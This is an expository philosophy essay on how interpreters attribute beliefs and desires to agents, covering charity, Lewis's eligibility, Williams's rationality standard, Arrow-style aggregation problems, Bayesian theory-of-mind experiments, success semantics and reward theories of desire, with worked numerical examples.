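Suppose the umbrella agent reads a forecast of heavy rain at breakfast, then works all day in a room without windows. By evening the sky is clear, but she takes her umbrella as she leaves. An interpreter who makes her beliefs as true as possible has to say that she thinks it is dry and find another reason for the umbrella, such as a wish for shade. An interpreter who makes her beliefs match his own will say that she expects snow if he has just heard a false report of snow. An interpreter who asks what it would be reasonable for her to believe, given her evidence, will say that she expects rain.

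Philosophers call the rule that gives the last answer the principle of humanity, a name Richard Grandy introduced. According to Jackman's *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (2003), it was one response to critics of charity, who pointed out that we often ascribe false and even inconsistent beliefs to people, and are often right to do so.

Jackman thinks these critics misunderstood the original principle. N. L. Wilson proposed only that a name refers to whichever individual makes most of the speaker's statements true. Jackman extends this to all of a speaker's words and to all her commitments, including ones she has never put into words, such as that her bed will not turn to oatmeal while she sleeps. He also gives more weight to more entrenched commitments, where one commitment is more entrenched than another if she would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of them was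 false.

The weighting matters in one of his examples, where someone feels drips from an air conditioner and says "It is raining". Maximising truth seems to require that her word "rain" cover the drips, since that would make the sentence true. But if she saw the air conditioner, she would presumably withdraw the remark and still believe that rain falls from clouds. An interpreter who gives entrenched beliefs more weight can therefore say that she was wrong about the weather.

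Jackman's principle starts from the sentences a speaker holds true and determines what those sentences mean. As he says, it does not determine which attitudes to ascribe to a hiker who suddenly meets a bear. Desires are also not true or false. An interpreter therefore can't use the principle to settle a tradeoff between belief and desire.

An interpreter who chose the agent's beliefs for their truth would go badly wrong about anything she cannot observe. He could move all the probability she gives to Lewis's equivalent worlds onto the actual one. If there is moss on the distant planet, he would interpret the agent as certain of it. If thieves took the famine relief, he would interpret the donor as having been certain that they would, and content with that. He would have a reason to reject the bubble interpretation, because there is in fact a world beyond the agent's surroundings, but he would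 also credit her with knowledge of everything she will never see.

Ordinary interpreters can check an agent's beliefs only against their own, so in practice trying to maximise truth means maximising agreement. This does least harm where nearly everyone agrees. Quine later advised translators to "save the obvious", that is, to translate a foreign speaker so that sentences nearly everyone would accept without hesitation come out true. Jackman distinguishes this advice from Wilson's principle. It is sound for "It is raining" in a downpour, but it does not help an interpreter find out whether a job applicant expects to get the job.

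### Lewis's limits on what people can want and think

Lewis adopted the principle of humanity in his later work. As Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis used it mainly to break ties between interpretations that fit a person's evidence and behaviour equally well. He put limits on basic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake. People's tastes differ enormously, but Lewis thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. He also limited which hypotheses a person finds plausible before seeing any evidence, since this affects how quickly evidence persuades her.

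The third limit is on the contents of beliefs and desires. Lewis ruled out interpreting people as having a basic desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. He also ruled out interpreting them as expecting unexamined emeralds to be "grue", usually defined as green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue if nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so observation alone does not favour expecting green over expecting grue.

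Lewis called contents that pass these tests "eligible". All three limits are presumptions that other evidence about a person can override. They add to a more basic requirement of coherence. In Elliott's formal model of a typical agent, a system of belief is a candidate only if its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

The limit on contents depends on a distinction between natural properties, which mark real similarities between things, and arbitrary ones such as being grue. Many readers took Lewis to hold, as a general theory, that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits its use, but Wolfgang Schwarz has argued that he never held this. Brian Weatherson accepts much of Schwarz's criticism but thinks the usual reading contains some truth. Elliott cites Schwarz and treats naturalness as one inessential factor among several.

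Applying the standards to earlier rival interpretations supports Elliott on this point, since an interpreter who relied on naturalness alone would have to keep some absurd ones:

| Rival interpretation | Most true beliefs | Most natural contents | Most reasonable, given the agent's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is certain that nothing exists beyond her surroundings | Reject | Reject, if the boundary is arbitrary | Reject |
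| The applicant thinks she is likelier to get the job than anyone else is | Depends on who gets it | Keep | Reject only if she has clear evidence about her chances |
| The man hates cake and always does what he hates | Keep | Keep | Reject |
| The man wants only to do whatever he does | Keep | Reject | Reject |

The man who hates cake but eats it every evening has true beliefs about what is on the table, and hating cake is as natural as liking it. An interpreter can reject this account of him only because it is unreasonable to do the opposite of what one wants every evening. Naturalness is more useful against the account on which a man wants only to do whatever he does, because the acts he would have to want have nothing else in common. Interpreters need this objection because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that they cannot rule out that account for being complicated.

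In another version of the bubble interpretation, the agent has no opinion about what lies beyond her surroundings. She then has no false beliefs about it, so an interpreter who only wanted to avoid ascribing falsehoods could keep this version. He needs the principle of humanity to reject it, on the ground that people who have always found more road past the next hill reasonably expect to find more.

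Naturalness does not help us choose between the two interpretations of the job applicant, because on both her beliefs are about the same three possibilities and only the numbers differ. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make this point about rival probability functions in general. They add that the philosopher Theodore Sider's broader notion of structure, which covers more than properties, does not help either, since neither function "carves nature at the joints" better than the other.

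The principle of humanity helps if the applicant's evidence is precise. If the firm has told her that a quarter of applicants like her get the job, half lose it to someone else and the rest see the post cancelled, it is reasonable for her to believe to degree 0.25 that she will get it, and the interpreter can reject 0.45. But if she knows only that her interview went fairly well, any degree of belief from 0.2 to 0.4 might be reasonable. Her degree of belief that someone else will get the job is 0.55 on the interpretation that gives her 0.2, and 0.35 on the one that gives her 0.4. So even an interpreter who ascribes only reasonable opinions cannot tell whether she thinks she or someone else is more likely to get the job.

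### Making the agent as responsive to reasons as possible

Lewis only sketched the principles of humanity and used them mainly to break ties. In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) replaces them with a single standard and makes it central. On this standard, the correct interpretation of an agent's inner states is the one that makes the agent most rational.

Williams begins with kinds of representation simpler than beliefs and desires. The metal strip in a thermostat bends by different amounts at different temperatures, and a given bend represents a certain range of temperatures because its function is to occur in that range. He explains what our perceptions represent in roughly this way, and gives a parallel account of the states that direct our movements. But he thinks this approach cannot explain beliefs and desires. In his example, Sally believes on good evidence that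 her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow, but it falls. Nothing in her has malfunctioned, even though the state of the world that her belief represents did not produce it.

Williams works out what Sally believes and wants from what she perceives and intends, together with facts about which beliefs a person's evidence justifies and which actions her beliefs and desires justify. He treats these facts about justification as basic rather than trying to derive them from physics. An interpretation can be coherent, with consistent beliefs and acts that serve the agent's aims, and still do badly by the standard of justification if the beliefs it gives her go beyond or against her evidence. The bubble interpretation is coherent, but it fails because the agent's evidence gives her no reason to think that the world stops where her experience does.

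Naturalness then follows from the standard, so the interpreter needn't assume it separately. *Reply to Critics* (Williams 2021) gives the example of a "twisted" interpretation, which assigns bizarre meanings to all of Sally's concepts so that the errors cancel out and each whole thought is true in the same circumstances as before. Twisted properties cannot explain anything. Someone who has seen many green emeralds has reason to conclude that all emeralds are green, because that would be a good explanation of what she has seen. If the interpreter takes her to be thinking about grue instead, her conclusion explains nothing, so on that interpretation she responds less well to her evidence.

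Imogen Dickie objected that whether this works depends on what the world is like. In her example, Sally notices that red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do, but in fact a demon is hitting balls at whim. Colour explains nothing in that world, so it is unclear why taking Sally's concept to be about redness makes her any more rational than taking it to be about a twisted substitute. Yet she is surely thinking about red balls. Williams replies that Sally's belief is false but justified. An explanation can be good given the available data without being true, and a way of forming beliefs can justify them if it reliably leads to the truth in normal circumstances. He counts the demon's world as abnormal even for people who have always lived there. His reply preserves the natural interpretation of Sally, but it depends on a disputable claim about which circumstances are normal.

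Williams's theory also answers part of an objection to charity. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter can't judge what Karla's evidence supports until he knows how she takes that evidence and what she believed beforehand. On Williams's account, the function of her perceptual states already determines the content of her evidence, and facts about justification limit what she could reasonably have believed before she had it.

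Adam Pautz objects to the part of Williams's account about perception. He imagines a perfect physical duplicate of Sally having the experience that Sally has when she sees a tomato, and thinks the duplicate would, like Sally, have some reason to believe that something round is in front of her. But if the duplicate came together by chance in a world with no other living things, her states would have no functions, so on Williams's account her experience would represent nothing. Williams accepts this and denies that her experience gives her any reason to believe anything. Such a case is unlikely to arise, but it shows how much the theory relies on an agent's history.

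In a doctoral thesis, Siantonas (2023) developed a rival standard, that the correct interpretation is the one on which the agent is best disposed to know things. Knowledge requires truth, so this would count against the bubble interpretation. It should also avoid crediting the agent with certainty about moss on the distant planet, since she would be right only by luck and so would not know it.

### Who decides what is reasonable

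Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three interpreters with different opinions, desires and evidence would each find a different interpretation of Karla the most charitable. Lewis can reply that the standards of charity belong to a common-sense psychology that the interpreters share, but he thought this psychology was imprecise and settled little about unusual cases. Williams can reply that the facts about what is reasonable do not depend on anyone's opinion, so at most one of the interpreters is right about Karla.

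That reply answers the objection about relativity, but it makes the theory harder to use. Interpreters have no agreed way to find out the facts about justification, and Armstrong and Mindermann cited evidence that people disagree about what is rational. The theory also falls short of Lewis's goal of showing how physical facts alone determine a person's beliefs and desires. Unless the facts about justification are themselves physical, an interpreter who knew every physical fact about Karla would still lack facts needed to work out what she believes and wants.

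### More reasonable than she really is

Hattiangadi (2014) argued in a talk, *The Impossibility of Radical Interpretation*, that maximising charity gives the wrong interpretation of nearly everyone. Karl, the person being interpreted, is neither perfectly rational nor all-knowing, so some incorrect interpretation will make him look more rational or better informed than the correct one does. For example, an interpreter who makes the overoptimistic job applicant as reasonable as possible will conclude that she has a more realistic view of her chances and a stronger desire for the job than she really does.

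A defender of Lewis can answer that he did not ask for the greatest possible rationality. Elliott stresses that Lewis expected people only to be near enough to rational, and to act, believe and desire in ways that more or less make sense. But both the optimistic applicant and the more sober applicant with the stronger desire meet this standard, so the interpreter cannot use it to choose between them. If the interpreter maximises rationality instead, he will attribute to people fewer errors than they really make.

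An interpreter who follows Williams has to choose the interpretation that makes the agent most reasonable, given everything he knows about her. If the applicant tells her friends that she will probably get the job, or starts looking at flats near the office before the decision, an interpreter who favours the sober interpretation has to explain this as insincerity or odd planning. She might then be more reasonable overall if interpreted as an optimist. If nothing she ever thinks, says or does, and nothing in her history, counts against the sober interpretation, Williams would have to accept it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, who assume that there is a fact about what Karla believes, would say that it could still be false.

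### Combining several standards

Williams's single standard covers both belief and action, and an interpreter may have to accept less reasonable beliefs to make the actions more reasonable, or the reverse. On one account, the man who eats cake every evening loves cake and cares too little about his health. On another he is misinformed about cake, and on a third he is weak-willed. The first makes his desires unreasonable, the second his beliefs and the third his choices, and each leaves him reasonable in the other two respects.

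Suppose that small further differences break the ties, so that the interpreter ranks the three like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | cake lover | weak-willed | misinformed |
| Desires | weak-willed | misinformed | cake lover |
| Choices | misinformed | cake lover | weak-willed |

The cake-lover interpretation is better than the weak-willed one in two respects, the weak-willed one is better than the misinformed one in two, and the misinformed one is better than the cake-lover one in two. So counting the respects in which each is better cannot identify the best interpretation overall. Voting theorists know the same pattern from elections, where a majority can prefer the first candidate to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

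Hattiangadi (2020), in *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem*, argues that the difficulty is general and cannot be solved. As she says elsewhere, charity, humanity and eligibility each seem to leave the right interpretation tied with bizarre ones, so the interpreter has to combine them. She treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the interpretations, and applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections, or a variant of it.

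The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes several conditions on a procedure for combining rankings. If every criterion ranks one interpretation above another, the overall ranking must too. No single criterion may always override the others. The overall order of any two interpretations must depend only on how the criteria rank those two. Except in the simplest cases, no procedure meets all of Arrow's conditions. Hattiangadi concludes that radical interpretation is impossible.

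One way out is to let a single criterion override the others. Giving one voter that power would be unfair, but the same objection does not apply to criteria. Lewis came close to this solution when he put fit first and used humanity to break ties. If the interpreter applied that order strictly, however, he would have to reject the weak-willed interpretation, because the man's choices do not maximise his expected utility, and nobody could ever count as weak-willed.

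Another way out is to use more than rankings. If the interpreter can say that the misinformed man's belief is slightly unreasonable and the weak-willed man's choices are very unreasonable, he can weigh one against the other. Hedden and Nebel (2024), who apply voting theory to concepts with several dimensions, warn that we have no reason to expect every dimension to allow the same kind of measurement. An interpreter may be able to measure how far someone's degree of belief is from what her evidence supports, but only rank her desires by how strange they are. He then needs to judge how much false belief is as bad as a given amount of strange desire. Hattiangadi considered several ways of avoiding Arrow's result and argued that none makes sense for radical interpretation. Weighing seems to make sense in ordinary cases, since people who know the man well usually settle on one account of him,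 though this may only show that they weigh things alike.

Sometimes we also need to compare the strength of different people's desires. *Affect, desire and interpretation* considers a planner who chooses between spending on education and keeping taxes as they are by adding up the strength of everyone's preferences. The sum means nothing unless the planner can compare one person's desires with another's. The choice of unit for utility, which was harmless with only one agent, now affects the result. The principle of humanity suggests assuming that people who have led similar lives want similar things about equally strongly, but this would hide any real difference in how much they care.

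### Strange aims

An interpreter who presumes that people want reasonable things will be slow to recognise someone who does not. Lewis's presumptions allow for some exceptions. A person who eats mud because she thinks it contains minerals she needs has no basic craving for mud, only an unusual belief about it. Lewis also identified a state by what it does in most people, so he would say that a man wants chocolate if he eats mud in the state that makes others look for chocolate. This accounts for strange behaviour in someone with an ordinary desire, but it does not help with a desire that nobody else has, because there are no typical cases to compare it with.

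Williams's standard has a related limit. He says the familiar results depend on assumptions about how human minds work and what is rational for creatures like us. To interpret an alien, we would need an account of alien psychology and alien rationality, or a theory of rationality that presupposes neither, and Williams says we don't have either readily available. Anyone who interprets a language model by asking what it would be reasonable for a person to want in its place faces the same problem.

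### How people do it

Psychologists have studied how people infer beliefs and desires together. In an experiment by Chris Baker and colleagues (2017), participants watched animations of a student walking across a campus to buy lunch from a food truck. A building hid one of the parking places, so the student had to walk round it to see which truck was there. The participants rated how much he wanted each kind of food and what he had expected to find behind the building.

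Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with a model that assumes the student plans rationally, given his beliefs and desires, and uses the rules of probability to infer those beliefs and desires from his path. The model's answers were close to people's. Versions without some of its parts did worse, including one that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were. Rules based only on how he moved also did worse.

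In a small example, a student walks past a Korean truck in plain view and goes round the building. The observer considers whether the student prefers Korean or Mexican food, and whether he thinks the Mexican truck is probably behind the building, and starts by treating all four combinations as equally likely. A student who prefers Mexican food would take this path 90 per cent of the time if he expected the truck to be there, and 30 per cent of the time if he did not. A student who prefers Korean food would take it 5 per cent of the time, whether or not he expected the truck. Multiplying each of these four probabilities by 0.25, the starting probability of each combination, gives 0.225, 0.075, 0.0125 and 0.0125, which add up to 0.325. The probability that he prefers Mexican food is therefore 0.3 / 0.325, or about 0.92, and the probability that he expected the truck is 0.2375 / 0.325, or about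 0.73.

The observer has learned about both unknowns from one walk, but only because of what he assumed. Suppose he also considers a student who dislikes Mexican food and always walks towards what he dislikes. This perverse student is just as likely to take the same path as the ordinary student, so seeing the path doesn't change the odds between them. If the observer began by thinking the perverse student a thousand times less likely, he still does. He rules that student out because of his prior opinion of what people are like, which plays the role that Lewis gave to the principle of humanity.

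Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) automated the method in *AutoToM*, which uses a large language model to read a story, suggest a few possible beliefs and goals for the characters, and estimate the probabilities that the calculation needs. If the result is too uncertain, the program adds another kind of mental state or looks further back in the story. Zhang and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results across several benchmarks. They also found that language models given only instructions still made systematic errors in complicated cases.

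The program considers only explanations that the language model generates as plausible, and these will rarely include a perverse student. It chooses between them using a score that rises with the certainty of the answer and falls with the number of mental states involved. Suppose the student has just started walking round the building, and a Lebanese truck is parked on the far side. If the program assumes that he can see every truck, it will confidently conclude that he wants Lebanese food, and this simple explanation will score highly. The mistake shows only if he sees the truck and turns back. The benchmarks can catch such mistakes because whoever wrote the questions also decided the answers, but someone interpreting a real person has no list of answers to check against.

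These experiments show that people share many assumptions about how others think and choose, and that a simple model of rational planning captures a good part of them. How much this helps us decide which interpretation is correct depends on the theory. For Jackman, charity helps determine what a speaker's words mean, so findings about how people interpret one another are unlikely to confirm or refute it. The findings are more relevant to Lewis, who defined beliefs and desires by their roles in common-sense psychology. Elliott compares our knowledge of that psychology to our knowledge of grammar, which we use without being able to state the rules. On this view, Baker's participants gave evidence of the rules, as native speakers do when linguists ask them whether a sentence sounds right, although they may have been wrong about what a particular student wanted for lunch.

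## Using the separate causal roles of belief and desire

Common-sense psychology describes the separate roles of beliefs and desires as well as how they jointly produce an act. A belief about the weather should change when the sky changes, whatever the believer wants. A person can act on the same belief to satisfy many different desires, and can draw on many beliefs to satisfy one desire. When people get what they want, the desire usually fades for a while, and they become more likely to repeat whatever worked. An interpreter can turn each of these regularities into a role constraint on belief alone or on desire alone.

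A woman carrying an umbrella in the rain could be interpreted as wanting to get soaked and believing that umbrellas funnel water down the neck. But if she believed this, she would also hold an umbrella over a bucket she wanted to fill, and if she wanted to get soaked, she would stand under a broken gutter. To explain why she does neither, a defender of this interpretation has to add another odd belief or desire, and each addition has its own consequences for how she would behave.

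In "The Teleological Theory of Representation", a chapter of *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) explains why belief and desire have separate jobs. An agent's desires vary because different results suit it at different times, and its beliefs vary because different means lead to the same result in different circumstances. He also argues that people really have both kinds of state, and do not merely behave as if they did. People can work out that a new shop round the corner is a way to get chocolate, which an insect with its fixed routines could not do. They also go on eating chocolate after learning that it is only making them fat, whereas a being that calculated directly how to leave the most descendants would give it up.

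### Combining one person's beliefs with another's desires

In the earlier example of the distant planet, two interpretations of a woman, here called Ruth, fitted equally well. On the pro-civilisation interpretation, her degrees of belief are 0.1 in no life, 0.2 in moss and 0.3 in a civilisation, and her utilities for these are 3, 6 and 9. On the anti-civilisation interpretation, her degrees of belief are 0.3 in no life, 0.3 in moss and 0 in a civilisation, and her utilities are 7, 7 and 5. The average utility, weighted by degree of belief, is 7 on both.

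In his test of fit, Lewis assigned a whole system of beliefs and desires to an agent's total physical state. Elliott points out that an interpreter could instead assign the beliefs to one part of that state and the utilities to another, an approach Lewis briefly said he preferred. Each part might then occur in other combinations, in other people or in Ruth at another time.

Suppose that Mia has the same belief state as Ruth but different desires, and that everyone agrees her utilities are 7, 7 and 5. Sam has the same desire state as Ruth but different beliefs, which everyone agrees are 0.3, 0.3 and 0. If the pro-civilisation interpretation of Ruth is right, the average for Mia is

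(0.1 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.6 = 3.6 / 0.6 = 6,

and the average for Sam is

(0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 + 0 × 9) / 0.6 = 2.7 / 0.6 = 4.5.

If the anti-civilisation interpretation is right, Mia and Sam have the same attitudes as Ruth, and both averages are 7. If these averages are what taking an umbrella is worth, and leaving it is worth 6.5, Mia will leave her umbrella on the pro-civilisation interpretation and take it on the anti-civilisation one.

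Elliott warns that different averages need not produce different choices. In the original example, leaving the umbrella was worth 4, so Mia and Sam would both take theirs on either interpretation. The agreement about Mia's utilities and Sam's beliefs also needs a justification, and a defender of the anti-civilisation interpretation could revise those too. Elliott reports a general result that limits such revisions. If there are finitely many worlds, and the interpreter considers every way of mixing beliefs with utilities, two systems of belief produce different patterns of averages unless one is a permutation of the other, meaning that it attaches the same numbers to different worlds. Most of the rivals that Lewis's argument produces are not permutations, so the test would rule out most of them if the differences in averages affected people's choices.

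The test cannot remove the permutations. Give Ruth degrees of belief of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and utilities of 9, 6 and 3. She now thinks a lifeless planet likeliest and wants it most, and the average is again 7:

(0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 3) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7.

An interpreter who exchanges "no life" and "civilisation" for Ruth can do the same for everyone else. Mia's utilities become 5, 7 and 7, and Sam's beliefs become 0, 0.3 and 0.3. The averages come out as before:

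| | Pro-civilisation | Anti-civilisation | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Mia (Ruth's beliefs, other desires) | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Sam (Ruth's desires, other beliefs) | 4.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

Interpretation B of the umbrella agent can survive the test in a similar way. Someone with her belief about rain, and stakes of 6 if it rains and 2 if it does not, would take an umbrella if A is right that the belief is 0.4, and leave it if B is right that the belief is 0.2. But a defender of B can rescale everybody's beliefs and stakes the way he rescaled hers, which leaves each person's predicted actions unchanged.

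Behaviour could also distinguish rival interpretations if people's values changed in a regular way with their beliefs, as in Elliott's case of the man whose concern for his partner grows only while he is confident of being loved. On the natural interpretation, the famine donor thinks that her gift feeds people, while on the swapped one she thinks that it makes the famine worse, and wants that. Giving is worth 9 to her on both. Suppose people come to care more about those they think they have helped. On the natural interpretation, the utility of feeding people might then rise from 10 to 12 by next year, which makes another gift worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. On the swapped interpretation, she does not think she has helped anyone, so giving is still worth 9. If she could spend the money on something worth 10, only the natural interpretation predicts that she will give again.

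However, the interpreter needs a reason to accept the rule in that form. Someone who swaps everyone's attitudes can restate it as "people who think they have harmed others come to want their harm more", which predicts the same gifts. A regularity in how values change can rule out a permutation only if something else has already settled what the beliefs and values are about.

### Truth as what makes acts succeed

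Success semantics tries to determine what a belief is about from the belief's role in satisfying desires. Ramsey suggested the idea in 1927. In the version Papineau discusses, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that acts based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. Suppose a man who wants chocolate walks to the corner shop. The walk will get him chocolate if the shop sells it, so his belief is that the shop sells chocolate. The same belief makes him take another road when he wants to avoid temptation, and point out the shop when a friend wants chocolate. The truth condition has to guarantee that all of these acts succeed.

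An act usually depends on several beliefs. If the man is wrong about the opening hours, for example, he will come home with nothing. Papineau therefore treats the principle as a set of simultaneous equations, one for each belief, and looks for truth conditions that solve them all. A lucky success does not make a false belief true, because a belief's truth condition has to guarantee success whenever someone acts on a belief of that type.

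Papineau applies the principle only where the agent holds the belief fully and acts without uncertainty, since a reasonable gamble can fail even when her beliefs are true. Success semantics may therefore help to show that the umbrella agent has a belief about rain, but not whether that belief is held with strength 0.4 or 0.2.

It also explains truth for beliefs by assuming that we know what satisfies a desire. One could add that a desire is satisfied by whatever results from acting on it when the accompanying beliefs are true. Papineau compares this to solving one equation with two unknowns, and the two principles allow rival interpretations just as Stalnaker's paired definitions do. For example, when a woman makes tea, an interpreter can say that she wants coffee and believes that she is making it. The interpreter can swap "tea" and "coffee" throughout her beliefs and desires without violating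 either principle.

### What ends a desire

An independent account of satisfaction would remove the circularity. In 1921 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the object of a desire is whatever makes the desire go away. The tea-drinker stops wanting a drink once she has had tea, which is some evidence that she wanted tea. But Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, notes that a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food and that a lifetime of failure can end an ambition. Papineau adds that eating salted peanuts may only strengthen the desire for them.

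The philosopher Jamie Whyte proposed a better test in *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991). What satisfies a desire ends it and also makes the agent more likely to act the same way the next time she has it. Someone who wants chocolate and finds some in the fridge will probably go back there when the desire returns. The sour milk fails this test because nobody goes back to it. The test also counts against the coffee interpretation, because tea ends the woman's desire and she keeps making it.

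Imitation cherries are a harder case. A woman who wants real cherries, but cannot tell them from good imitations, will stop wanting cherries after eating the imitations and go back to the same stall. Whyte replied that the object of a desire is what would reward the agent in normal conditions, meaning conditions in which the reward would persist however much her senses improved. Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that we cannot decide what counts as an improvement without assumptions about what the woman wants. For example, being able to recognise imitation cherries seems relevant, but being able to see atoms does not. *Success Semantics*, a thesis on the theory, tries to avoid this circularity by starting from "immediate desires", whose content does not depend on the content of any other state. A craving for a cherry-like taste might be one, since an imitation with the right taste satisfies it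 completely.

Some desires, such as wanting to be cremated or wanting one's distant descendants to prosper, are satisfied only after the person who has them is dead, so their satisfaction cannot reward that person. Whyte handled these in three steps. He used reward to find the objects of some basic desires, used those to find the truth conditions of the beliefs people act on to satisfy them, and then used the beliefs to find the objects of the remaining desires.

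Chandler argues that the second step fails. Suppose a clerk brings a man tea when he asks for it, and the man also asks the clerk to arrange his cremation. A single belief, that the clerk does what the man asks, might lie behind both requests. But if the interpreter knows only that the man wants tea, the interpreter could take this belief to be that the clerk brings tea on request. To find the belief's truth condition, the interpreter has to know every desire it serves, including the desire about cremation, which is what the interpreter is trying to work out. If the belief served only the desire for tea, the interpreter could not use it to learn what the man wants done about cremation.

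A defender of Whyte could borrow Papineau's simultaneous equations and solve for the belief and the remaining desires together. The basic desires would be held fixed, and the defender would have to show that they leave only one solution. Chandler also doubts the principle behind the third step, because acts based on true beliefs have many effects that the agent does not care about. Asking the clerk for tea may wake a man asleep in the next room, which was not part of the desire. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, also considers the problems of success semantics unsolved.

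### What a desire was selected to do

Papineau avoids this circularity by appealing to selection, which includes individual learning as well as evolution. On his account, a thing's purpose is to produce some effect if the thing exists now because selection favoured things that produced that effect. A heart's purpose is to circulate blood, even if it fails to do so. A desire's satisfaction condition is the effect it has the purpose of producing. Once an interpreter knows what desires are for, he can use the success principle to find the truth conditions of beliefs.

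If people want to be dry when it rains because this kind of desire kept their ancestors warm by getting them under cover, the funnel interpretation is false. The rival interpretation, that a man hates cake and always does what he hates, also fails if selection preserved the state because it led to eating. Papineau thinks the theory can settle questions that everyday psychology leaves open. He imagines a woman who often wants to visit a certain spot in a park but cannot say whether she goes for the flowers or for the restful atmosphere. There is still a fact about which effect of her earlier visits kept the desire going, and on his theory that effect is what she wants.

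The American philosopher Ruth Millikan also explained mental content through biological function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) groups her account with Papineau's and shows why function explains desire better than a disposition to act does. A tennis player who believes that a certain way of serving will make him double-fault may become so nervous that he serves that way. He acts as if he wanted to double-fault, but nothing in him has the function of producing double faults.

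Selection can also favour a false belief. Soldiers who believe they won't be hurt may flinch less, and evolution may have given people a tendency to believe this even when they will probably be injured. If a belief were true whenever selection favoured having it, this one would be true of many soldiers who are about to be wounded. Papineau answers by separating the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to help satisfy desires, from special purposes such as preventing flinching. In his example, Cuthbert Coward would rather stay unhurt than win. If Cuthbert goes into battle believing he won't be hurt, he will get what he wants only if that belief is true.

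A further difficulty is that selection works through chains of effects. Wanting sweet food led our ancestors to eat it, eating it gave them energy, and energy helped them to leave descendants. The interpreter needs a reason to choose one link as the object of the desire, and the separate roles of belief and desire can help to supply one. People who learn that a food is bad for them often still want it, and people who learn that sex will not lead to children often still want sex. If the desire were for health or for children, the new belief should have redirected it. This method identifies the object less clearly when two effects always occur together, because the agent never acts on a belief that one will occur without the other.

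The best-known counterexample to Papineau's theory is an agent with no history, like the chance duplicate of Sally that Pautz used against Williams's account of perception. On Papineau's theory, the duplicate has no beliefs or desires, though it would go to the fridge and ask for chocolate as Sally would. Papineau replies that he is proposing a theory of what beliefs are, not analysing what people ordinarily mean by "belief". Such a theory can overturn some ordinary judgements, as the physical theory of liquids does by counting glass as a liquid. This reply is fair only if the theory gets most ordinary cases right, which Papineau accepts. He also admits that people attribute desires successfully without knowing anything about selection.

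If learning counts as selection, then selection does not require ancestors. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the training of language models satisfies the selection condition on representing the world. But they find the evidence inconclusive on whether these models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to count as having beliefs and desires.

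### What an agent learns from rewards

The philosopher Fred Dretske explained desires by their role in learning, holding that a desire determines which outcomes will reinforce the behaviour that produced them. Papineau objects that people can satisfy a desire without reinforcing the behaviour that satisfied it. He has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, yet he has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. He thinks reinforcement is a primitive substitute for knowing things such as that the shop sells chocolate, and that an animal with such beliefs does not always need it.

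Dretske's defender can reply that Papineau has changed the test. Whyte's version required only that the man become more likely to go to the shop when he next wants chocolate, as he presumably does. But this might be because he has learned where the chocolate is, in which case his belief has changed. An interpreter who sees him return to the shop cannot tell whether his earlier success strengthened a habit or gave him that belief.

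The philosopher Timothy Schroeder located the relevant learning in the brain's reward system. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, sets out the theory in the form Schroeder later gave it with Nomy Arpaly. On this theory, to want something for its own sake is to be organised so that representing it as the case tends to produce a reward signal. The brain continually compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected. Receiving more than expected strengthens the behaviour that led to the reward, and receiving less weakens it.

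Not everything a person does produces such a signal. The American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If a desire is just a disposition to act, this man wants radios to be on. The reward theory requires more than the disposition. For the same reason, it excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's agent who wants only to do whatever he does, unless all his acts happen to reward him. It also excludes the man who hates cake and eats it every evening, if cake rewards him in this sense.

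The signal could in principle separate even interpretations A and B. Suppose the umbrella agent will get a prize if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, and does not otherwise care about the weather. Let *r* be the prize's reward value and *p* be how strongly her reward system expects rain, so the expected reward is *p* × *r*. If it rains, the signal is *r* − *p* × *r*, or (1 − *p*) × *r*. If it stays dry, the signal is −*p* × *r*. The size of the signal for rain divided by its size for dry weather is (1 − *p*) / *p*, which does not depend on the prize's value. This ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 on A and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 on B.

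The calculation depends on the assumption that the system's expectation matches her belief, but Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish the two. For example, someone may be convinced that a meal will be disappointing while his mouth waters at the sight of it. The interpreter would have measured the kind of expectation that makes the mouth water, and would need a further reason to treat it as her belief about rain. Pober notes that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain circuits Schroeder identified compute reward at all.

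Pober's main objection is that a reward may not be what the person wanted. Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs but tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer remembers adoring a chocolate bar as a child, buys one with his mouth watering, and finds it sickly. Since the frog legs rewarded Marge and the chocolate did not reward Homer, the theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along and that he did not want the bar. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge wanted things that taste like chicken but did not know that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Marge came to want frog legs only after eating them and that Homer did want the bar. The dispute is a belief–desire tradeoff, since the reply preserves the theory by attributing different desires to Marge and Homer,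 along with ignorance in her case and a false belief in his.

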